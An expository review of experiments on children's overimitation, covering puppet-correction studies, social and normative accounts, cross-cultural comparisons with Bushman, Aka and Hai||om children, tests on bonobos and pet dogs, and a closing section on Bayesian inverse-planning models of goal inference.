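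But memory doesn't explain all the results. Using the stick was unnecessary in both versions of the box, yet 77% of the older children used it when the box was locked, compared with 43% when it was unlocked. Sequence length can't account for this, since both sequences had four steps. One possible reason is that children had to remove the stick to unlock the box, so they already had it in their hands. The two versions were also used in separate experiments, at different places and times, so small differences between them are hard to interpret.

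The video with useless steps also may not have been a clean test of overimitation, because children may have thought the steps were necessary. Children who saw no demonstration rarely discovered that they could pull the chamber open by hand, even though the cover was transparent. Speidel and colleagues therefore showed 43 other children the easy method first. Almost all of them copied it, but they added useless steps after watching the longer video. Half of the older children now used the stick, although they had just opened the box without it.

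This conflicts with Schleihauf's 2018 result. Speidel and colleagues suggest that different rewards may be one reason. The children in Schleihauf's study could keep the ball they took from the box, so they had something to lose by using a longer method. The children who had to retrieve the star did not keep it, and they received stickers whether or not they found it. They may have been more interested in learning a new way to open the box.

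Memory also explains only why children leave steps out, not why a child who remembers all four steps performs the useless ones. And it is unlikely to explain why overimitation increased between the ages of five and eight in the experiment by Marsh and colleagues, where each task had only one useless action. The increase appeared with live demonstrations but not with videos.

### Problems with the method

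Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies of overimitation in *‘Over-imitation’*, using a strict sense of the term that excludes copying the useless steps on Horner and Whiten's opaque box. But Speidel's box shows that a child may not understand what is behind a wall even when it is transparent. A group that sees no demonstration can help by showing whether children can find the short method by themselves.

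The review also lists many differences between experiments that could affect the results, such as whether the demonstration is live, how often it is repeated, what the experimenter says and whether the demonstrator stays in the room. Several features of laboratory tests may increase copying. Children may copy every step to show that they were paying attention, or because they assume that a new toy comes with rules. They also have little reason to be efficient, because nothing bad will happen if they are slow. The zoo study makes it unlikely that overimitation is purely a product of the laboratory, but the rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often children overimitate at home.

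Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, criticise the common practice of scoring each action as either copied or not. A child who taps a box once gets the same score as one who taps it five times, and the score does not reflect grip or, often, the order of actions. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration. A yes-or-no score would be the same for that child as for one who twisted it once. Such scores can show that a demonstration makes a useless step more common, but not whether children copy the movement or only its effect on the box. Some recent studies distinguish between children who copy the number of repetitions exactly and those who copy it approximately.

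Rewards make it hard to identify children's motives. Marin and colleagues note that a toy or sticker may be worth more to one child than another, and that researchers often don't make clear whether children can keep it. Rewards also complicate comparisons with chimpanzees, since a hungry animal may want its food quickly, while a child may enjoy playing with the bolt more than getting a sticker. Some researchers now measure how much children like the rewards.

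Most demonstrators have been adults the children did not know. Some studies with parents, teachers, puppets and robots have found that children overimitate familiar demonstrators more, while others have found that they do so less. Even a stranger may have spent several minutes playing with the child before the test, and published methods rarely describe this. Results from these experiments may therefore not apply to children who learn mainly from siblings or grandparents.

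Marin and colleagues also found few, if any, tasks without a visible product or reward, though recent work has begun to include goals that children cannot observe. In their example, Nahua children in Mexico help prepare bread for the Day of the Dead, partly to welcome the spirits of their ancestors. The children can see whether the bread has baked but not whether the ancestors have come, so they cannot check which steps were needed to welcome them.

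## Experiments on rules, rituals and belonging

Researchers have proposed two alternatives to the causal account of overimitation, in which children mistake a useless step for a necessary one. According to the normative account, children treat the step as part of how people do the activity. According to the affiliation account, they copy it to be like the demonstrator or to get along with them. For example, a child who helps to bake bread for the Day of the Dead may have no opinion about what each step does to the dough. The child may follow the steps because bread made any other way would be the wrong bread, or because the child wants to do what the rest of the family is doing.

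### Correcting a puppet

A child could tap a box before opening it for any of these reasons, so researchers also watch what children do when someone else leaves out the tap. If tapping is a rule of the game, a player who skips it has made a mistake even if the box opens. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) point out that a child may follow a rule just to please adults or avoid punishment, but that these motives don't readily explain why a child would scold someone else for breaking it.

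Ben Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds about a useless step before the children took their turn. According to Marsh and colleagues, 10% of the children who went on to copy the step gave a causal reason for it. The other 90% couldn't say why they would do it, which is evidence against the idea that they mistakenly thought it was needed, but doesn't show that they had a rule in mind. In 2012, Kenward reported that preschoolers criticised another player for leaving out a useless step.

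Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds on three games. In one, the useful action was lifting barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell, and the useless action was turning a clock hand on a separate box. Some children first saw that the bell could ring. The experimenter then said she would show them something else, "daxing", and performed both actions. The other children saw both actions without this preview, and the experimenter called the actions "ringing the bells". The first introduction emphasised the method, while the second emphasised the result.

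Each child had a turn while the experimenter looked away. A puppet then played two rounds, announcing each time that she was going to dax or ring the bells. She turned the clock hand in one round and left out that step in the other, and the bell rang both times. After each round, the experimenter asked the child whether the puppet had played correctly. Then the child played again.

Every child copied a useless step in at least one game before the puppet played, and all but one did so afterwards, although the overall rate of copying fell. Children clearly objected in 29% of the trials in which the puppet skipped the step and almost never when she included it. About half of them objected at least once, mostly in words like "No, you must do it like this". The introduction made no significant difference to copying, but children objected slightly more after the one that emphasised the method.

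Some children objected after the bell had rung, when they could no longer think the puppet was about to fail. This is hard to explain if they believed the clock hand made the bell ring. The five-year-olds also tended to say the puppet was wrong to skip the step and right to include it. The three-year-olds' answers were no better than guesses, perhaps because the questions were too hard for them.

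The procedure encouraged children to find fault. The puppet had made deliberate mistakes during the warm-up so that children would get used to correcting her, and the repeated question about whether she had played correctly suggested that she might not have. This can't explain why children objected to one kind of turn and not the other, but it makes 29% a poor estimate of how often children correct each other during games. Half of the children copied the useless steps without objecting. They may have been too shy to object, or they may have copied for some other reason.

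### Daxing or finding a puzzle piece

In later experiments, Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *Over-imitation is not automatic*, kept the demonstration the same and varied what children were asked to do. An experimenter put two loose pieces into a puzzle. She then demonstrated "daxing", a useless action followed by turning over a transparent cup to get another piece, and asked the child either to dax or to find a puzzle piece. She had warned the children beforehand that she sometimes did "extra and silly" things, so that they would not all copy everything regardless of the request.

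The 32 children, who were about four and a half on average, copied the useless action in 74% of trials when asked to dax and in 29% when asked for the result. All 29 children who completed every trial as planned copied at least once when asked to dax, and 16 of them never copied when asked for the result. In six of the 17 cases in which children performed the useless action after a request for the result, they explained that they were daxing, so these cases were not failures to adjust to the request.

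In a second experiment, a puppet always skipped the useless action. Seven of 15 children objected at least once when she had said she was going to dax, compared with two of 15 when she had said she was not going to dax but to collect a puzzle piece. The numbers were six and one when counting only objections made after she had succeeded.

Children therefore seem to have remembered the useless action separately from the actions that produced the result. If they had automatically assumed it was necessary, they would have treated it as necessary whatever the experimenter asked for. The results are weaker evidence that children see rules where nobody has mentioned one, because the experimenter had given them a word for the whole sequence. A puppet who says she will dax and then does something else has misused the word, and children might object to that as they would if she called a cat a dog.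 The earlier experiment is better evidence, because children objected to how the puppet "rang the bells" even though that phrase only described the result.

The children who copied most were no more likely to object than the others. The experiment could easily have missed a connection, because the groups were small and copying was very common, at 85% of trials. Still, if belief in a rule were the main cause of both copying and objecting, we would expect the children who copied most to be more likely to object.

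### Is overimitation irrational?

Keupp and colleagues argue that overimitation can be a reasonable response to a demonstration. An observer can describe the same behaviour at several levels, such as moving a foot, kicking a ball and scoring a goal. Some parts of an activity matter because of what they cause, while others matter because they are part of the activity itself. Carrying a football into the net would be more reliable than kicking it, but it would not count as scoring a goal.

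A child who thinks the activity is ringing a bell can skip the step with the clock hand, but a child who thinks it is daxing can't, because that step is part of daxing. Both children act efficiently given their goals. The second child emulates a goal and copies an action at once, like the learner in the example by Lopes and colleagues.

The argument would be circular if the copying were the only evidence for the goal. We could say that any child who copied a useless step had adopted the whole sequence as the goal, and that any child who left it out had not. The experiments on daxing avoid this problem because the researchers predicted in advance which request would produce more copying. An experiment by Keupp, Bancken and colleagues also helps. Children were less likely to copy a useless step that destroyed someone else's valuable object, but they still copied it more when the activity seemed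 conventional, so they seem to have weighed the convention against the damage.

Children can also be too quick to see a convention. Keupp and colleagues suggest calling this "promiscuous normativity", because some of their participants enforced the clock-hand action even after an introduction that emphasised the bell. In other research, three-year-olds inferred rules from an adult's behaviour and enforced them on others, even though the adult had said and done nothing to suggest a rule.

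### Signs of a ritual

Besides using a new word, adults can tell children that the method matters by presenting actions as a convention. In 2013, Patricia Herrmann and colleagues compared this kind of wording with wording that presented the actions as a way to get a result. Children copied more faithfully after the conventional wording, and Keupp and colleagues note that they also gave more conventional explanations for what they did. Children also copied more faithfully when they saw two people perform the actions in unison. Two people rarely match each other's movements by chance, so a child may infer that there is an agreed way to do it.

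Cristine Legare and colleagues reported in 2015 that children also copy more faithfully when the objects end up where they started. If someone moves a peg around a board and puts it back, no result explains the movement, so an observer may conclude that the movement was the goal. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) lists this among several cues that lead people to interpret an action as a ritual, along with repetition, redundancy, normative language, causal opacity and the presence of another person.

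It isn't clear that children need any idea of ritual to respond to such a cue. When an action changes nothing, a learner has no result to emulate and must either copy the movement or do something unrelated. Meltzoff's 18-month-olds copied aimless handling of toys, presumably without thinking of it as a ritual.

Bifocal stance theory, which Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse proposed in 2022, builds on this distinction. It holds that people can view the same behaviour in two ways and switch between them. In the instrumental stance, they want a result and copy only what seems necessary to get it. In the ritual stance, they copy faithfully to bond with others or show that they belong to a group. The threat of exclusion makes people more likely to adopt the ritual stance. The theory is meant to explain how people can preserve traditions and also improve their tools.

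An important objection is that people often copy faithfully when they care only about the result. Someone preparing cassava for the first time should follow each step exactly to avoid being poisoned, not to join a group. Working out what each step is for takes effort and may lead to a wrong answer. Copying takes less thought but leaves the learner less able to adapt if the ingredients or equipment change. On this view, how faithfully people copy depends on whether a more flexible understanding is worth the effort and the risk of error. Rituals can also allow substitutions. One medieval charm for curing a rabid dog required particular words written on barley bread, but allowed another bread if barley bread was unavailable.

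The objection fits some of the puzzle-box results. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, for example, children copied more if they had already failed, although failure gave them no obvious new reason to bond with the demonstrator. Faithful copying alone therefore does not show that a learner is in the ritual stance. Researchers also need some other sign, such as the learner's explanations or objections.

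### Copying to belong

In *The Social Side of Imitation*, Over and Carpenter centre their explanation on the need to belong. They distinguish learning goals from social goals, and a child can have either or both. Children who mainly want to learn a skill tend to copy selectively, although they may copy exactly if they doubt their ability. Children who want to be like the demonstrator, or who feel pressure to fit in, copy faithfully. Learning the rules of one's group involves both kinds of goal, so this account overlaps with the normative one.

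Several experiments support a social motive for copying. Children copied an adult more faithfully after watching videos in which a group of shapes excluded another shape. They also copied useless steps more often when the demonstrator stayed in the room. *I wanna be like you* (Dragon and Poulin-Dubois, 2025) describes an experiment in which a barrier stood between five-year-olds and the demonstrator. The children performed the action above the barrier, where the demonstrator could see it, even though this often made their copying less accurate. A child interested only in learning the action would have had no reason to do this.

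Other results fit less well. In a 2025 study using a ball-tossing game, older preschoolers overimitated more when they were included by the other players than when they were excluded. Eye contact usually makes people mimic each other more, but the older children tested by Marsh and colleagues copied more useless actions when the demonstrator did not make eye contact. The zoo visitors who copied a stranger's useless steps had not interacted with her. Whiten and colleagues think social theories explain this poorly and favour the idea that people copy first and refine later. The visitors could still have been following what they took to be the rules of the task, since a rule can apply to people who never meet.

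Dragon and Poulin-Dubois, who found that toddlers rarely overimitated, also tested whether overimitation was linked to social preference in their 73 participants. An experimenter opened three boxes, performing two useful steps and a useless one, such as tapping the lid, on each. The toddlers reproduced 89% of the useful steps but only 16% of the useless ones, and 41% of the toddlers copied a useless step at least once. Counting late and approximate copies raised this last figure to 71%.

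To measure social preference, the researchers showed the toddlers a video of a woman and a robot holding identical soft toys. Two real toys then appeared below the screen, as if the woman and the robot were each offering one. Toddlers who preferred the woman's toy overimitated no more than those who preferred the robot's. But the toddlers as a group chose the woman's toy 51% of the time, and on average they chose a toy in only about two of the four trials. A test that detects no preference for people over robots is unlikely to reveal which toddlers most want to be like other people, so the result is weak evidence on whether toddlers overimitate for social reasons. The researchers suspect that a link between social preference and overimitation appears later, and told Neuroscience News that they had found one at four and a half, in a study not yet published at the time.

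Nguyen, Tunçgenç and colleagues (2025), in *Motor synchrony, social learning and closeness in group play settings*, tried to create a bond instead of measuring an existing one. Seventy-five children, aged five and a half on average, each played a clapping game with two adults. Through headphones, the child and one adult heard the same beat, while the other adult heard a faster or slower one. Each adult then made a useless gesture with a stick before getting a toy fish out of a transparent box in her own way. Both adults went behind a curtain while the child had a turn.

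Sixteen children copied the gesture of the adult who shared their beat, 19 copied the other adult's, and 40 copied neither. The researchers reported a Bayes factor of 0.045, meaning the data fitted the hypothesis of no effect about 22 times better than the hypothesis of an effect. This exaggerates the evidence for no effect, because the analysis combined the children who copied neither gesture with those who copied the adult on the other beat. Comparing only the children who copied one of the adults is more informative, and it shows no sign of a preference.

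The clapping game also didn't make children feel closer to either adult, so the experiment couldn't show whether feeling closer makes them copy more. Video tracking showed that the children were about equally out of time with both adults. After the game, they were no more likely than before to choose a seat beside the adult who shared their beat. In pilot tests with one adult at a time, the difference in synchrony had been large. Watching two people clap at different speeds was probably too confusing.

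### A kind demonstrator and an unkind one

Schleihauf and Hoehl used a more dramatic way to influence whom children liked. Three adults coloured pictures with a child aged from just under five to six. One adult tore up another's picture and threw it away. The third comforted the victim and gave her a new picture to colour.

Either the unkind or the kind adult then performed four useless steps: she clapped, pushed a lever on a transparent box, tapped a magnetic rod against her palm and pressed a button on the box. She then used the rod to take a marble from the box, and the child had a turn alone. Next, the other adult took out a marble without the useless steps, and the child had another turn alone. A separate group of children saw no demonstration.

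| Useless step on the first turn | No demonstration (28 children) | After the unkind adult (33) | After the kind adult (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clapping | 0% | 12% | 21% |
| Pushing the lever | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| Tapping the rod on the palm | 0% | 24% | 54% |
| Pressing the button | 11% | 67% | 82% |

On the first turn, children performed an average of 1.6 useless steps after watching the unkind adult and 2.1 after watching the kind one, a difference that was not significant. Both groups performed more than the children who had seen no demonstration, who averaged 0.6. Half of the children who had seen no demonstration pushed the lever anyway, so much of the lever-pushing was probably curiosity. The button is therefore better evidence that children will copy someone who has just behaved badly.

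After children saw the short method, the average number of useless steps they performed fell to 1.0 among those who had first watched the unkind adult and 1.2 among those who had first watched the kind one. Only the kind adult's group remained significantly above the level without a demonstration. Schleihauf and Hoehl interpret this as support for a dual-process account. On this account, children at first quickly copy steps that look useful, without considering whether they like the demonstrator, but once they know a shorter method, they think about whether to keep the useless steps, and social motives begin to matter.

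The evidence for the second part is weak. The two groups did not differ significantly on the second turn, and copying did not fall significantly more in either group. Only one group was significantly above the comparison level, but this does not show that the groups differed. The children were also alone during their turns, which may have weakened any social motive. If they did favour the kind adult, it may have been because they trusted her to know the rules rather than because they wanted to be like her.

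According to the account, steps with no contact with the box also make children stop and think, because these steps obviously can't affect it. If so, liking the demonstrator should matter for those steps even on the first turn. The figures for tapping the rod on the palm fit this prediction, but this is one step of four, picked out after the results were known, and the statistical analysis showed no sign that the demonstrator's behaviour mattered more for steps without contact.

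On the first turn, children overall copied 66% of the steps that touched the box and 27% of those that didn't. This difference is a problem for purely social accounts, because clapping would be as good a way to resemble someone as pressing a button. In the 2013 experiment, by contrast, every child copied at least one action on a detached object. Those objects were part of the equipment for a game, so children may have seen using them as part of playing it.

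### Where the accounts make different predictions

Because each account can explain why a child copies a useless step once, the most informative experiments change something afterwards.

| What changes | Causal mistake | Rule | Wish to affiliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child sees the short method work | Stops copying | Keeps copying if the activity is the same | Keeps copying to resemble the first demonstrator |
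| Someone asks only for the result | Keeps copying | Copies less | Depends on what that person seems to want |
| A puppet skips the step and succeeds | Has no reason to object | Objects if the puppet claims to be doing the activity | Has no obvious reason to object |
| The demonstrator leaves | No change | Little change, unless the child breaks rules when alone | Copies less |
| The demonstrator is unkind | No change | Little change, unless the child doubts that the demonstrator knows the rules | Copies less |

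The dual-process account predicts no change (the first pattern in the last row) until the child has a reason to reconsider the steps, and less copying after that.

Keupp and colleagues also describe a way to test whether children copy to follow rules or to affiliate. An adult would teach a child that daxing includes turning the clock hand, and the child would then play with a likeable partner who says "let's dax" but skips that step. A child who wants to be like the partner should skip it too, while one who thinks it is part of daxing should turn the clock hand and perhaps correct the partner.

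In a 2011 experiment by Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank, children saw one adult use a method with useless steps and another use the short method. They later tended to use the method of whichever adult was with them. This fits the view that children copy to affiliate with others, but they may also have thought that each adult had her own version of the game. Having both adults call the activity by the same name would make that explanation less likely.

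## Overimitation compared across cultures and species

Most of the children in the experiments on rules and belonging lived in Western countries, where parents often show a child an object and point out how it works. Children brought up this way might come to expect that whatever an adult does in front of them is worth copying. In other places, adults teach much less. A Bushman father in southern Africa, for instance, doesn't instruct his son in using a bow and arrow, and the boy learns by watching hunts and practising. Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli therefore predicted that Bushman children would overimitate less than Western children. (Some people consider the word "Bushman" derogatory, but the communities in these studies prefer it.)

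### Brisbane, the Kalahari and the Congo Basin

*Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition* (2010) reports an experiment with three opaque boxes. On one, an adult moved a stick in circles on the lid, which did nothing, and then used the stick to force open a door that was easier to open by hand. Eight children in Brisbane and eight in the Kalahari saw these demonstrations. The Brisbane children copied the useless action on an average of 2.5 of the three boxes and the Kalahari children on 2.9, compared with 0.1 for children who saw no demonstration. Eight children per group is very few, but the results showed no hint of the predicted difference between the two groups.

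A second experiment, with 62 Bushman children aged two to 13, makes it less likely that children copied the circling because they thought it released a catch hidden in the opaque boxes. Some of them first tried the boxes alone, and ten opened all three by hand. After watching an adult, all ten used the tool and added the useless actions. Children also copied visitors and members of their own community about equally often, so they probably weren't copying out of politeness to a foreign stranger.

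Nielsen and Tomaselli suggested that overimitation might be a universal human trait. In *Where Culture Takes Hold* (2014), Nielsen, Mushin and colleagues added 19 Aboriginal Australian children to larger samples of Bushman and urban Australian children and found high rates of overimitation in all three groups.

Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, objected that the Bushman and Aboriginal communities had long been in close contact with Western society and no longer lived as hunter-gatherers. They tested the Aka, who still hunt and gather in the rainforest of the Central African Republic, and their neighbours the Ngandu, who farm and have schools. A man from the participant's own community opened a transparent box three times. Each time he performed four useless steps, such as tapping the sides, and then two that produced a piece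 of bubble gum. Nineteen Aka children and 20 Ngandu children, aged four to seven, and ten Aka adults watched this demonstration.

Among those who got the gum, 60% of the Aka children left out every useless step, compared with 15% of the Ngandu children and 11% of the Aka adults. In earlier British experiments with similar boxes, no children of about this age had mainly emulated.

The 60% is nine children out of fifteen, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. Aka children were significantly more likely than Ngandu children to leave out all the useless actions, but the average number of useless actions did not differ significantly between the two groups. Aka children differed from Aka adults on more measures than they did from Ngandu children.

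Berl and Hewlett offer two main explanations. The Aka value personal autonomy and treat one another as equals regardless of age, so an adult's way of doing something may carry less authority with a child. Aka children may also grow up with objects whose workings they can see, and so have less need to copy every action. Neither explanation easily accounts for the Aka adults, who grew up in the same culture and copied the most.

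The test itself may have contributed, since six steps are a lot for a young child to remember and an unfamiliar plastic box may be more daunting to a child who has few manufactured toys. When the researchers gave the box to nine Aka children without a demonstration, only four did anything with it. The demonstrator mattered too. The researchers had first trained a Ngandu man to demonstrate for the Aka, but many Aka children, especially girls, declined to take part out of deference to him. If they had stayed and copied him, the Aka might have appeared to overimitate readily.

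Stengelin and colleagues used tasks that demanded less attention and memory to compare Hai||om children in Namibia, whose people were hunter-gatherers until recently, with children in a German city. Similar proportions of both groups overimitated at least once, but the German children who did so overimitated more consistently across tasks. This fits the suspicion that a long demonstration exaggerated the Aka result, though the Aka and the Hai||om may simply differ. In another experiment, with 125 Hai||om, Ovambo and German children aged three to eight, all three groups copied more when the adult was present than absent, so the social side of copying is not limited to Western children.

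### Boys, girls and missing toys

*Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (Frick, Clément and Gruber, 2017) reports an unexpected difference between boys and girls. The researchers gave 208 children aged five to 12, in a French city and in rural Serbia, a pipe-cleaner, a piece of string and the bucket-in-a-bottle task that Frick used again in 2021. Eighty of the children who failed then watched an experimenter lay the string around the bottle, which served no purpose, and bend the pipe-cleaner into a hook.

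Only 22 of the 80 children copied the step with the string, at almost the same rate in France and Serbia. Seventeen of the 38 boys copied it, but only five of the 42 girls did. This sex difference was similar in France, where the experimenter was a man, and in Serbia, where the experimenters were women. Frick and colleagues suggest that boys pay more attention to all the available objects when they solve a problem with tools. Curiosity about the string can't fully explain the copying, because only one of 61 children who saw just the hook being made touched the string. Earlier studies that looked for a sex difference had generally found none, so the finding needs to be replicated. The agreement between the two countries is only weak evidence of universality, since all the children attended school.

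Both sexes copied less than children usually do with puzzle boxes. They had just failed at the task, and some said "Oh yes!" when they saw the hook. The experimenter then asked them to get the reward rather than to copy the experimenter's actions.

Nielsen, Grant and Tomaselli (2022), in *The cost–benefit trade-off in young children's overimitation behaviour*, asked whether children lose anything by copying. They tested 108 Australian and Bushman children aged three to six, and analysed the results of 87. The apparatus was two boxes with a rod between them. Sliding the rod one way unlocked one box and locked the other. An adult tapped a cube on a lid three times, used a stick to push the cube against the rod, and opened the box that this unlocked. The adult then put one toy in that box and two in the other. Each child had two turns, with another demonstration before the second.

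Children in both communities copied the tapping, making close to the demonstrated number of taps. One Australian child only tapped, 57 times on the first turn and 62 on the second, and the researchers excluded that child from the analysis of tapping. A child who copied the whole routine twice would get two toys, while one who understood the rod could get four. Children who had seen the taps got an average of 2.2 toys, as did children who had seen the adult move the rod without tapping. Children who had seen no demonstration got 1.6. The differences were not significant and were in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction.

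One interpretation is that overimitation does little harm. The other, which Nielsen and colleagues also consider, is that the demonstration should have helped the children much more than it did. It showed them how to unlock a box, but they failed to use this knowledge to reach the fuller one. In either case, the children lost a toy by pushing the rod in the demonstrator's direction after the toys had made the other direction better. The useless step, tapping, only took time. The experiment therefore tests ordinary imitation in a changed situation. Copying worked about as well as exploring without help, and much worse than understanding the rod would have.

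The Bushman children who saw no demonstration never moved the rod with the stick, while the Australian children did so in about half of their turns. Yet the Bushman children got slightly more toys on average. Children's use of an experimenter's tool is evidently a poor measure of how well they can solve the problem.

### Bonobos and other apes

Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees stopped poking the rod into the useless top hole when they could see inside the box. Nielsen and Susianto reported in 2010 that captive orangutans also did not overimitate. But in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, Clay and Tennie point out that these experiments were poor tests of whether apes copy movements. An ape that already uses sticks could poke one into the top hole because the demonstrator drew its attention there.

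Clay and Tennie used gestures that did not move any part of the box. A human demonstrator either rubbed the back of one hand on a small wooden box and then rotated the wrist in the air, or traced a cross on the lid and then ran a finger around the groove. The demonstrator then opened the box and gave the observer the reward inside. After three demonstrations, the observer received an identical-looking box that could not be opened, so that it might try the gestures once its usual methods had failed.

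Of 53 children aged three to five, 42 copied at least one gesture, while none of 19 children in a control group produced any. None of the 46 bonobos copied a gesture. They pounded, bit, kicked and shook the box, and ten handed it back to the experimenter. The researchers had chosen bonobos partly because they are more tolerant and attentive to others than chimpanzees, which should have made them more likely to copy the gestures.

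With 46 animals, a true rate above about 8% is unlikely under these conditions. However, the conditions differed between the children and the bonobos. The children watched an adult of their own species and could win a sticker. The bonobos, most of them orphaned by the bushmeat and pet trades, watched a human and were tested before their morning feed, with a piece of apple as the reward.

Clay and Tennie reply that untrained chimpanzees had also failed to copy new actions from another chimpanzee. This fairly answers the objection about species, but the test was different. In that experiment, by Tennie and colleagues, the demonstrator was rewarded for the actions themselves, so copying them was not obviously useless. If chimpanzees don't copy a new action even when it seems to earn a reward, their failure to copy useless actions may have little to do with good judgement about causes.

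### Dogs and their caregivers

Unlike most laboratory apes, pet dogs have a close bond with a particular human and spend their lives learning what that human wants. In *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?*, Huber, Popovová and colleagues (2018) tested 60 pet dogs. Each dog saw one demonstration, in which its caregiver got down on hands and knees and touched a blue dot and then a yellow dot on a wall with their nose. The caregiver also used their nose to slide open a small door more than a metre away and reach a piece of sausage. The researchers kept the dots and the door apart so that the dogs would be less likely to think that touching the dots opened the door.

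| What the dog did (15 dogs in each group) | Saw dots, then door | Saw door, then dots | Saw dots only | Saw door only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touched at least one dot | 7 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Touched both dots | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Opened the door | 5 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Touched the dots in order and slid the door the right way | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly half of the dogs that saw a person touch the dots touched at least one themselves. Most of these dogs may not have been imitating, since a dog that sees its caregiver's nose touch a spot on the wall may go and investigate that spot. Only two dogs reproduced the whole demonstration accurately. Dogs with more training were more likely to copy, which suggests that they treated the test as another lesson or game.

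Joy, a Weimaraner trained to copy on command, copied less exactly earlier in the same line of research. She watched her caregiver jump where there was no obstacle, then jumped over a real hurdle nearby.

According to *Watched or not*, a later experiment by Huber's group found that dogs overimitated their caregiver more than a stranger. That suggests a social motive, but more direct tests have found little support for one. In *Overimitation in Dogs*, Huber, Kubala and Cimarelli (2022) found no significant overall link between overimitation and the quality of a dog's relationship with its caregiver. In *Socially priming dogs in an overimitation task*, when a stranger acted threateningly, dogs that had overimitated stayed no closer to their caregiver than dogs that had not.

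In that experiment, when dogs both got the sausage and copied the useless action, they copied it after getting the sausage 85% of the time. A dog that thought the dots released the food would have touched them first. In *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, Mackie and Huber (2024) let some dogs learn beforehand how to get a ball out of a bucket. This experience affected when the dogs copied a useless step onto a box, but not how often. Misunderstanding cause and effect is therefore unlikely to be the main reason dogs overimitate. They may copy to please the caregiver, or they may just explore once they have the reward.

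### What counts, and who demonstrates

Whether only humans overimitate depends partly on the definition. Hoehl and colleagues require deliberate, faithful copying of steps that the learner can perceive to be unnecessary, which is hard to establish for a dog. Huber and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnston, Holden and Santos in which 75% of dogs and 54% of dingoes moved a useless lever on a puzzle box on their first attempt. Huber's team questions how a dog watching from a metre away would know that the lever does nothing. The dogs used the lever less over four attempts, which Johnston's team took as evidence against overimitation. Huber's team emphasises how many dogs used it at first.

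If overimitation means only that a demonstration makes a useless step more common, many dogs overimitate. If the learner must match the movements, very few dogs do, and the difference between children and bonobos is large. But the stricter standard also excludes some children. In the experiment by Lyons and colleagues, most of the children who copied the useless basket turn used an easier movement than the one demonstrated. It would be unfair to count them as overimitators but not a dog that touches one dot instead of two.

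The demonstrator's species also matters, but it doesn't fully explain the results, since dogs copied humans and apes have failed to copy even other apes. The demonstrator's familiarity may matter more. The chimpanzees with grass in their ears, for example, may have copied a groupmate, with no experimenter involved. A fairer test of apes would have a trusted groupmate demonstrate a way of getting food with a visibly useless step added, and would include a control group.

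Most of the Aka adults and six of the fifteen successful children copied at least one useless step, so the Aka are not a counterexample to the claim that overimitation occurs in every human society. The Aka and German–Hai||om results fit poorly with the stronger claim that children everywhere overimitate at the same age and to the same extent. It is harder to establish that only humans overimitate, because apes that don't overimitate under some conditions might do so under others, and one convincing case would refute the claim.

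Researchers who compare one captive group of apes with one group of Western children can easily mistake a difference in upbringing for a difference between species. Testing several populations of each species would help. Sauciuc and Persson describe a study of how infants share attention with a partner that sampled humans and chimpanzees in three settings each. Infants of both species differed between settings, and the human and chimpanzee ranges overlapped.

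## Mathematical models of how people infer goals

A learner who copies a useless step and one who leaves it out may have reasoned about the demonstrator in the same way but reached different answers. Researchers have described this reasoning as inverse planning, a calculation that works backwards from what somebody did to their goal. The principle of rational action, which Gergely and Csibra used to explain infants' behaviour, already expresses the idea in words, but it doesn't quantify how much one odd action should change an observer's mind.

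### Bayes' rule and the noisy planner

An observer starts with some idea of how likely each goal is, written P(goal), and of how likely someone with that goal is to act in a certain way, written P(action | goal). Multiplying the two gives the probability that a person has the goal and takes the action. That probability also equals P(action) × P(goal | action), since the order in which we consider the goal and the action makes no difference. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by P(action) gives Bayes' rule:

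P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

P(action) is the same for every goal, so an observer can leave it out when comparing goals, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The probability of a goal given an action is therefore proportional to the probability of the action given the goal times the prior, which is how likely the goal seemed before the observer saw the action.

The middle term, P(action | goal), is the hard one because the observer has to know what people with each goal would do, even in situations the observer has never seen. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) calculated this term with a planning algorithm. The paper described a maze as a Markov decision problem, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the result and penalty of each action. Standing still or stepping north, south,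 east or west carried a penalty of 1, and a diagonal step carried a penalty of about 1.41. The penalties stopped when the agent reached its goal. From this list, a computer can work out the route with the lowest total penalty from any square to any goal.

A perfect planner would always take the route that needs the least effort, so a single misstep would rule out a goal. Baker and colleagues avoided this by adding noise with a softmax rule, which makes the chance of an action proportional to exp(β × value). The value is minus the expected effort of reaching the goal through that action. The slope β sets how reliably the planner picks the better action. At β = 0, it chooses at random. At β = 1, an action whose value is one unit higher is 2.7 times as likely as the alternative, and at β = 2 it is 7.4 times as likely.

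### Aliens in a maze

To test this against human judgment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 adults a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the adults rated how likely each goal was. When the alien walked around a solid wall, the adults rated goals A and B about equally likely, because it was on the shortest route to both. When the wall had a gap and the alien still walked around it, they rated B less likely, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

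In a second experiment, another 16 adults saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien's goal had been earlier. In a third, 23 adults saw complete paths to a goal and predicted which route the alien would take from a new starting point. The researchers compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards.

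| Correlation with people's judgments | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

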